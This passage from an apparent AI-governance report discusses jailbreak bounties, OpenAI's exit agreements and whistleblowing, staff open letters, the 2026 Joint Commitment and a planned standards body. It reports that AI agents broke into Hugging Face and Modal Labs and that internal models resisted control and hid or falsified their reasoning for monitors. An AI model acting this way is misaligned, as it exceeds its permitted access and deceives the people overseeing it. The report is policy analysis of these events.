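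The sums are small for the companies. A prize of $25,000 is about ten days' pay for the researcher earning $900,000 a year. Someone with a rare skill might earn more by selling a jailbreak privately, although most participants probably also want the reputation, and selling to criminals is risky. Rewarding only the first success also discourages people with a good job and limited spare time, because everyone else gets nothing.

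Automated testing may soon reduce the need for these contests, since Anthropic's own system has already matched its bounty hunters. Outsiders remain useful because they may think of attacks the system would miss, and because the company doesn't control what they try. But the jailbreak prizes pay only for finding flaws in a model's defences, not for showing that a company has broken its own safety framework, as the Midas Project tried to do with GPT-5.3-Codex.

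## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right of staff to raise concerns

A company's employees are often the first to know when it breaks a safety promise. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements gave former employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet about such breaches.

### How the exit clause worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in shares, which vested over time. Employees at most technology companies treat vested shares as their own property, like salary they have already received. OpenAI made people who left sign for theirs:

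1. The company sent the departing employee an agreement to give up legal claims against it and never to criticise it.
2. The agreement was itself secret, so anyone who admitted that it existed was in breach of it.
3. An employee who didn't sign within 60 days stood to lose all their vested shares.

In at least two cases the papers expired after seven days instead of 60, which left little time to find a lawyer.

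OpenAI could also put pressure on departing staff by excluding them from share sales. Its shares didn't trade on a stock exchange, so staff usually had to wait for the company to organise a sale. OpenAI told one former employee who refused to sign the exit agreement that they would be excluded from future sales, which could have left them with shares worth millions on paper and no way to sell them.

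Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. According to AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk.

### Six days in May

The news site Vox revealed the agreement on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel shares. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause, so the signature doesn't prove that Altman knew about those powers.

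Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and other executives answered questions about the agreement at a staff meeting on 22 May. The next day OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed the agreement. It also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that most former employees were freed from the ban, but not those whose agreements bound both sides.

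OpenAI's withdrawal of the clause is more strongly linked to staff pressure than any other decision by an AI company on safety or openness. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had noticed the problem about a month before the first article. It announced nothing in that month, then withdrew the clause within six days of the article. The press contributed to this outcome, but former employees had supplied the documents. Current employees also had their own money at stake, because all of them would leave one day, so the safety researchers had allies throughout the company.

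Even after the withdrawal, William Saunders complained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that OpenAI had not clarified whether it might still exclude critics from share sales. The company had said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price and that it didn't expect this to change. Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that the agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that August, worried that the agreements were stopping staff from going to regulators.

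In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a court to hear their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and accused the company of betraying its mission, according to Fortune (2025). Under the old agreement, they could have lost their shares for that filing.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the next four years.

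*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

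The wording would have made the promise hard to enforce. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023, the team might have expected 20,000 of them in each of the four years. But one of Kahn's sources said the promise could also mean 5 per cent a year, or 5,000 chips. It could even mean 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. The team would then have had 1,000 or 2,000 chips until July 2026 and at least 14,000 after that, and nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

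OpenAI disbanded the team long before then. Sutskever and Leike left in the same week of May 2024, and the company moved the remaining 25 or so members to other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, at least eight more researchers had left, including co-founder John Schulman, according to Fortune (2024).

These resignations embarrassed OpenAI but don't seem to have restored the team's access to chips, and they may have made the problem worse. Most of Kahn's sources thought access had deteriorated after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped coming to work. None of the team's remaining members had enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed, saying the shortage dated from the team's first days.

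The exit agreement also helped to hide the shortage. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their vested shares or both. Outsiders learned of problems with the promise only after the team was gone.

### The four demands of the "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account while governments did not, and that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously.

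They asked companies to:

1. drop any agreement that bans criticism over risks, and never use vested pay to punish it;
2. set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

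The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because a leak about a model's dangers could also help someone exploit them. The letter limited this demand by stating that staff should use internal channels first, once adequate ones exist. Companies and staff are likely to disagree over who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed, since a company would almost always say that its own process had worked.

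The table compares the demands with what three companies have published.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism | Removed from standard exit papers in 2024, with an exception for mutual agreements | Promises not to use contracts to stop staff raising safety concerns in public | No published policy |
| Anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous line, from which a concern may reach the board; staff can go to regulators; no independent body | Anonymous line for breaches of its scaling policy; a board member handles complaints about the officer in charge; no independent body | No published policy |
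| Freedom to raise concerns in public | Promised only for reports to authorities | Yes, for safety concerns | No published policy |
| Protection for leaks as a last resort | No, except where EU law requires it | No published promise | No published policy |

### How a safety complaint travels through OpenAI

OpenAI opened its anonymous line in April 2024, a month before the exit agreement became public, so the scandal over the agreement can't have caused the line to open. The company first published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. AIWI connects the publication with the controversy over the exit agreement. That connection is plausible, though OpenAI's critics included senators and journalists as well as staff.

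The current version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), bans retaliation and sets out two procedures. For misconduct reports, investigators gather documents, interview people and decide whether someone broke a law or a company policy. For safety concerns, the compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already decided.

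This second procedure would work well if a team had overlooked a danger. It would do much less if the chief executive had understood the danger and accepted it, because OpenAI's framework leaves that decision to the chief executive. An employee who thought that the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke the framework would probably have had to use this procedure, because OpenAI treats breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct only if they are intentional or illegal, and it maintained that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

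AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) still considers the policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier developer. OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, although it told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when it received them. The policy still has gaps, including no appeal process and no direct route to the board's committee. Staff may also be unable to enforce the ban on retaliation in court, since most US technology companies can dismiss employees without giving a reason.

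AIWI also warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, and cites research that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal law. That figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. If 95 per cent of whistleblowers told their employer first, they could make up 90 per cent of the cases even if each faced a lower risk than people who went straight to a regulator. The advice to see a lawyer first is still sensible, because some federal protections cover only people who have also reported to the regulator.

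### Narrower and unpublished policies

Anthropic gives its staff more freedom to speak in public than OpenAI does, but its published reporting policy is narrower. AIWI notes that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had not published its internal rules on other kinds of misconduct. The usefulness of the anonymous reporting channel therefore depends on how much Anthropic commits to in the scaling policy, and version 3.0 removed the most demanding commitment. An employee who thinks that Anthropic is training a model too soon may have no breach to report, but could raise the concern in an internal forum for suggesting safety improvements, which Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes.

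Google DeepMind had not published a whistleblowing policy by January 2026, but its staff aren't necessarily less protected. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7, which is too close to rank them. Google scored 10 for the range of people it protects, against 3 for OpenAI, which has since rewritten its policy. But Google scored only 2 for how easily those people can find its policy, and former employees and contractors can't rely on a protection they haven't read.

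### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 gives some of these promises legal force. A frontier developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to stop them. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate.

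SB 53 also addresses part of a complaint in the 2024 letter, that whistleblower protections mostly covered illegal acts while many AI risks were not yet illegal. The law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so an employee can now report a broken safety promise as a breach of the law.

Large developers must offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter. AIWI found no commitment to the monthly or quarterly updates in OpenAI's policy, though the company may provide them anyway.

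SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, though OpenAI's anonymous line is open to everyone who works there. SB 53 also doesn't protect people who go to journalists, so it leaves out most of the letter's third demand and all of its fourth. It does little for staff outside California, and Congress had not passed the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act when AIWI reviewed the policy in January 2026.

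### The staff letter of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The Decoder points out that it did not call for a pause. The statement had 1,224 signatories the next day (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) and 1,386 by November (Pielemeier, *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, 2026).

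Far more people signed than in 2024, and most used their names. But 267 of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list from the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Some may simply have wanted to avoid attention online. Still, it is striking that nearly a quarter hid their names on a statement that senior executives also signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

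The statement is weak evidence of pressure on management because executives supported it. Dario Amodei signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories also didn't ask any company to act alone. In the two-company example, they were asking the government to change the rewards for both companies, which even an executive with no intention of slowing down alone could support.

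There is no sign that the statement caused OpenAI's August slowdown. Altman said the break-in had forced the company to pause its training, and the first restrictions came before the statement appeared. The signatures may have made a longer slowdown easier to announce.

### Fears about unreleased models

By November, staff were criticising their employers more directly, though anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. The models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while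 others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought their executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were.

Two dozen sources can't show how common these fears are in companies with thousands of employees, and the most worried people are the most likely to talk to a reporter. The report is better evidence that the disagreement had become serious than that most staff took one side.

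One proposal was to keep the most powerful models inside the companies. That would stop customers from misusing them, but the model that broke into Hugging Face was internal. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Six days later, Amodei announced the training delay and the halt to general releases of new frontier models. The article can't have caused the delay, because Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned it to Mills, but the worries behind the article may well have contributed. Anthropic had faced a resignation over safety and public criticism from prominent researchers that year, and it needed the same people to carry out its alignment work. However, no public document shows that staff demanded the delay.

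### When staff speak up and when they stay quiet

Staff have power over AI companies because few people can do their jobs and rivals would gladly hire them. They don't always use that power to promote safety. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used it against the board that was supposed to restrain the company, forcing Altman's return.

A single critic is in a much weaker position. Suppose an employee has $2 million in vested shares and $3 million that will vest over the next few years, and thinks that criticising the company carries a 10 per cent chance of dismissal. If the company could cancel both after a dismissal, the expected cost of speaking out would be $500,000. If it could cancel only the unvested shares, the expected cost would still be $300,000. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* likewise says that OpenAI's staff could lose lucrative future payouts if the company dismissed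 them.

An open letter changes this calculation because a company can't dismiss a thousand researchers at once. If the chance of dismissal falls to one in a thousand, the expected cost is only $3,000. But a thousand people have to agree on the text. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown, perhaps because its signatories disagreed about a good deal.

Loyalty can keep employees quiet even when financial pressure doesn't. Many joined because they thought their company was more careful than its rivals, and they may worry that a public complaint will help a less careful competitor.

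Quitting often costs an employee less money than staying to complain, because a rival company may replace the shares they lose. Quitting can also influence the company, particularly if recruits start asking why people left. But employees who quit lose access to the next model's test results and can no longer argue about its release.

The two OpenAI disputes of 2024 ended so differently partly because of who stood to gain. Withdrawing the exit clause protected every employee's shares and required the company to give up little. Keeping the computing promise would have helped a team of about 25 people and taken scarce chips from their colleagues.

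## The Joint Commitment of September 2026 and the planned industry standards body

A company that takes a costly precaution alone may lose ground to rivals that skip it. In 2026 the leading developers tried to make promises together. On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a one-page safety agreement with President Trump at the White House. By then Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a standards body to write common rules for frontier model developers.

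### The four layers

The signatories called their agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its premise, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, is that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
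2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The layers require little that OpenAI or Anthropic don't already do. OpenAI already monitors its training runs and has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release. Anthropic already has outside evaluators working in its offices. Meta would probably have to change more, since the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had criticised it for giving its board no power over releases.

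The phrase "auditor or evaluator" gives companies a lot of choice over how they are checked. An auditor usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures, while an evaluator such as METR tests the models or the safeguards directly. A company could meet this wording by hiring an accounting firm to inspect its records, without ever letting an outsider try to break its safeguards.

The words "as intended" matter even more, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company tests each model with 50 questions about cyberattacks and releases any model that answers fewer than 45 correctly. An auditor could truthfully report that staff ran every test and applied the limit every time, even if a model that answers 44 correctly is far too dangerous to release. Accountants distinguish the design of a control from its operation, and the second and third layers concern only its operation.

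### How the layers compare with the three lines model

Banks and other large companies often organise risk management around the "three lines model", which the Institute of Internal Auditors revised in 2020. The people who do the work form the first line and are responsible for its risks. The second line consists of risk and compliance specialists, who set limits and challenge the first. The third consists of internal auditors, who check the other two, report to the board, and stay independent of management.

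| Role | In a bank | Nearest part of the Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| First line | Loan officers | Layer 1, internal controls |
| Second line | Risk department, which limits how much they can lend | No separate layer |
| Third line | Internal auditors | Layer 2, internal team |
| External assurance | Accounting firm | Layer 3, external auditor or evaluator |
| Governing body | Board of directors | Layer 4, board committee |

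The missing second line is the group that would tell a product team its limit of 45 questions is too lax. A company can still set up such a group, as OpenAI did with its Safety Advisory Group, but it could satisfy all four layers without one.

The internal team also has to both check the controls and make sure problems get fixed, two jobs that the three lines model keeps apart. An internal auditor who takes charge of a repair would later have to judge their own work, and might be slow to report that the repair had failed.

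Even the full model has a mixed record. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security before the financial crisis, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the staff who brought in the money. An internal team is useful only if executives have to listen to it, and AI companies may have the same problem as the banks. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in, while executives called for faster testing.

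### What "morally binding" leaves out

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to help run the US government committee that reviews foreign investments, examined the wording of the Joint Commitment. By law, any agreement that committee requires from a company must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The Joint Commitment would fail this test because the companies wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" have the four layers, which doesn't oblige any of them to do so. Martin also considers the text less detailed than the White House pledges of 2023.

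The companies used "will" only in their promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. They also had the most reason to want this promise, because competition law makes meetings between rivals risky and a president's signature might discourage federal officials from objecting.

The agreement also does little about hidden breaches. In the repeated two-company game, each company stays careful because the other would notice if it stopped. An external auditor could make breaches easier to notice, but under the fourth layer the auditor reports to the audited company's own board, so Google would still not know whether Meta's controls worked.

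Other laws could make the promises partly enforceable. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that wrote the four layers into its published safety framework would have a legal duty to keep them. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which can include breaking a public promise. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out that he left out the commission.

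Martin's main criticism is that the agreement doesn't change which spending is profitable. A company will move money, staff and chips to safety for business reasons only if the next dollar spent there earns as much as the next dollar spent on a more capable model. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it has little to spare for unprofitable spending. In the two-company example, a company earns 2 more by skipping the checks when its rival is careful, and breaking a vague promise with no penalty is unlikely to hurt its reputation enough to cancel that gain.

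Supporters see the agreement as a first step. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that "this is a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. The agreement at least committed Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had resisted new AI rules, to the idea that outsiders should check frontier developers.

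### Dates for December and January

The agreement had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, and Elon Musk runs both companies.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces one |
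| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a board meeting at which a committee of independent directors checks how well the company has complied | Whether the company confirms the meeting |

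These dates are an improvement because on 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, whereas in October nobody could have shown that a company had broken the agreement. But the promises remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on 31 December and receive the first report in 2028.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards to audit against. This could be useful if the auditors help make the standards stricter. But an auditor who helps write a standard and hopes to keep the client may be less willing to criticize the standard.

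The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names no auditor or committee for any of the six companies. Some could meet part of the agreement with what they already have. For example, OpenAI could put forward its existing committee, and Anthropic could name one of its current evaluators. The deadlines will reveal more about Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which had disclosed less outside scrutiny.

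Only the board meeting commitment includes the qualifier "aim". It is also the easiest commitment in the table to meet, because a company could do so by having a few directors meet for an afternoon.

The White House's AI task force gives the companies some reason to meet the January deadlines, because soon afterwards it has to decide whether self-regulation is enough. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), chairs the task force. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise on how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of models.

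### From Hassabis's essay to a Standards Authority

The plan for a standards body began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. Hassabis argued that developers were locked in a race in which new abilities were outpacing anyone's understanding of them. He proposed that the United States set up an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

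The system would work as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and decides what scores make a model "frontier-class". It updates them as AI improves.
2. A company with such a model shares it with the body up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, tests the model for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safeguards.
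4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition for releasing a frontier model in the US market.

Developers would help write the first tests. Later, the body would create secret tests so that companies couldn't train their models to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that the body should have a majority of independent directors and, ideally, start work before the end of the year. He also expected companies to value the "frontier" label as a mark of prestige. That may be true for a newcomer, but Google and OpenAI have little need for the label because they are already known for building advanced models.

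The idea quickly won support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman among its backers, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, thought it better than direct government regulation of frontier models. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei preferred something stronger, a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with the power to block a model from its first day.

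The White House considered creating a body under the SEC, and Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal. The proposal then stalled. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, which summarises reporting by The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

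OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight. The body's provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The working group wanted it to support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors.

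The group hadn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's AI centre already does some testing, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. 李 names several people the group had considered for senior posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as scientific advisers, METR's Beth Barnes and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list.

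Certifying auditors would fill a gap in the Joint Commitment, which doesn't define who is qualified or independent enough to be an auditor. But the six signatories have to hire their auditors by 31 December, and the Authority's founders hoped to launch it between the end of 2026 and early 2027. The companies will therefore probably choose their auditors before anyone can certify them.

Membership was also unsettled. The working group didn't expect to assess Meta or most open-source developers in the first round, although their models could come under the Authority's standards once the models were capable enough. Meta's position is consistent if its main concern is who controls the rules. It signed an agreement that lets each company choose its own controls and auditor. It opposed a government-backed body that could have defined both, and it would probably have little influence over a body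 that three of its competitors founded.

The last detailed account of the plan dates from late September. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the founders had not specified what enforcement powers the authority would have. By early December there was no public sign that it had opened.

### FINRA and the Frontier Model Forum

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members. It writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and settles disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join, so FINRA can end a broker's business by expelling it. This is a far stronger penalty than the chemical industry's association had. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its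 decisions.

The AI industry already has an association for frontier safety, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members share information about threats and publish guidance on topics such as testing. The Forum doesn't license anyone, and it can't fine a member or stop a release.

| | FINRA | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority, as planned |
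|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary | Undecided |
| Government overseer | SEC | None | None |
| Main work | Writes rules, inspects and licenses | Shares information and publishes guidance | Sets standards and certifies auditors |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business | None beyond membership | Not announced |

The planned Authority would do work like FINRA's, but its powers would be closer to the Forum's. According to 李's summary, one person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the underlying problem. The Forum's founders now want a second body, which suggests that they found the first too weak, but could also mean that they wanted one in which Meta had no vote.

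Both sides can cite the history of brokers' self-regulation. Congress first provided for brokers' associations in 1938, and membership was voluntary. But members could deny outsiders the favourable terms they gave one another, which put outsiders at a disadvantage. Congress made membership compulsory for nearly all brokers in 1983. So a voluntary body can become mandatory, and until then it can attract members by offering benefits that outsiders can't get. But the change took 45 years, and Hassabis thinks AI that matches all human cognitive abilities is probably only a few years away.

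Even with legal backing, FINRA has had trouble policing the firms that fund it. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to follow the rules properly. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA didn't use the label in the first year, although at least 13 firms appeared to deserve it based on public records. SLCG advises firms that work on securities lawsuits, so it isn't neutral, but it's hard to see a good reason for FINRA to have restricted no firms in a year.

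### Should the leading companies write the rules?

Critics worry that three leading companies would write rules that suit themselves. The companies could choose tests that their own models pass easily, or make compliance so expensive that smaller rivals give up. If testing a model costs $5 million, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 5% for one that brings in $100 million.

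Hassabis answers that models below the frontier would be exempt, which would spare start-ups and universities. Independent directors and secret tests would also make it harder for Google or OpenAI to shape the rules in their own favor. These are good safeguards if the Authority adopts them, but they come from the July proposal for a federally overseen body, and the Authority's founders haven't published a governing structure.

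The exemption also creates a safety risk. The body would keep raising its benchmarks to match the newest models, so a model that was at the frontier last year might be exempt from testing this year, though it would be just as dangerous. Hassabis himself warned Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have today's cyber abilities and far more dangerous biological ones. A fixed capability threshold, like those in the companies' own safety frameworks, would address this risk better than a moving one.

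### Rivals that agree to slow down

US competition law forbids companies from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and three rivals agreeing to delay their models could look a lot like that. Shared testing standards are much safer legally, since many industries have them. The power to coordinate a slowdown is the most difficult one in Hassabis's proposal, and it may also be the most valuable in an emergency.

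Amodei has asked the government to waive the rules so that developers can work together on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature on the Joint Commitment could plausibly suggest that federal enforcers wouldn't act against them. But the signature doesn't exempt developers from the rules. A later administration could enforce them, and state attorneys general and private companies can bring their own cases. The courts have shielded much of FINRA's work from such cases because the SEC supervises it. The Authority's founders may have given up their best defence by going ahead without government oversight.

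Companies can also use fear of a lawsuit as an excuse for not slowing down. No competition law stops a company from slowing down by itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI each did in 2026.

### Companies that stay outside, and members that cheat

A company that stays out of the Authority avoids the burden of its standards but still benefits if they prevent a disaster or calm the public. In the two-company example, such a company would join while its rival stays careful only if the prestige of membership were worth more than 2.

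Foreign developers add to the problem. That July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the law required companies to pass the tests before selling in the United States, foreign companies that wanted American customers would have to comply too. But Kahn points out that a government building a model for its own military wouldn't care about access to the US market.

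Members could also ignore the rules. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, along with independent audits of whether companies met the standards. His proposal would be much better than Hassabis's wording, in which formalisation "could quickly follow" once the tests have been shown to work. Somebody has to judge whether they work, and members that dislike the tests would have a reason to keep finding faults.

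The body could create some penalties without a law by publishing the names of members that fail or withdrawing certification from a lenient auditor. Large customers might then refuse to buy from the affected company. Whether insurers and courts would also reward certified companies depends partly on proposals for state-approved certifiers. Publishing a failure would still create a stronger incentive than anything in the Joint Commitment, because rivals and customers would learn which company had been careless.

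INPO, the nuclear operators' association, had the backing of a regulator that could shut down a plant. The Authority would have no such regulator, but its members would know that the US government had already forced one of them to withdraw its best models.

### When the government presses

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not require a licence. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, identifies it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

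Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful models. Axios reports that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established rules or procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July after talks and testing with the Commerce Department. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

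Early access was therefore voluntary mostly in name. Suppose a new model earns its developer $200 million a week, so that a freeze of two and a half weeks would cost $500 million. If refusing the government early access raised the chance of such a freeze by 20 percentage points, refusing would cost the company $100 million on average. Granting access might cost almost nothing, because the company could spend the same 30 days on its own final tests.

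A threat of that size can outweigh the gain from skipping a precaution, which public grades and moral promises seem unable to do. But it rewards companies for satisfying officials, which amounts to being careful only if the officials judge safety well. Nuclear operators know which rules they have to follow to keep their licences, but AI developers had no comparable published rules in June, so they couldn't tell which precautions would protect them. A company might even conclude that it was safest to disclose less about what its models can do.

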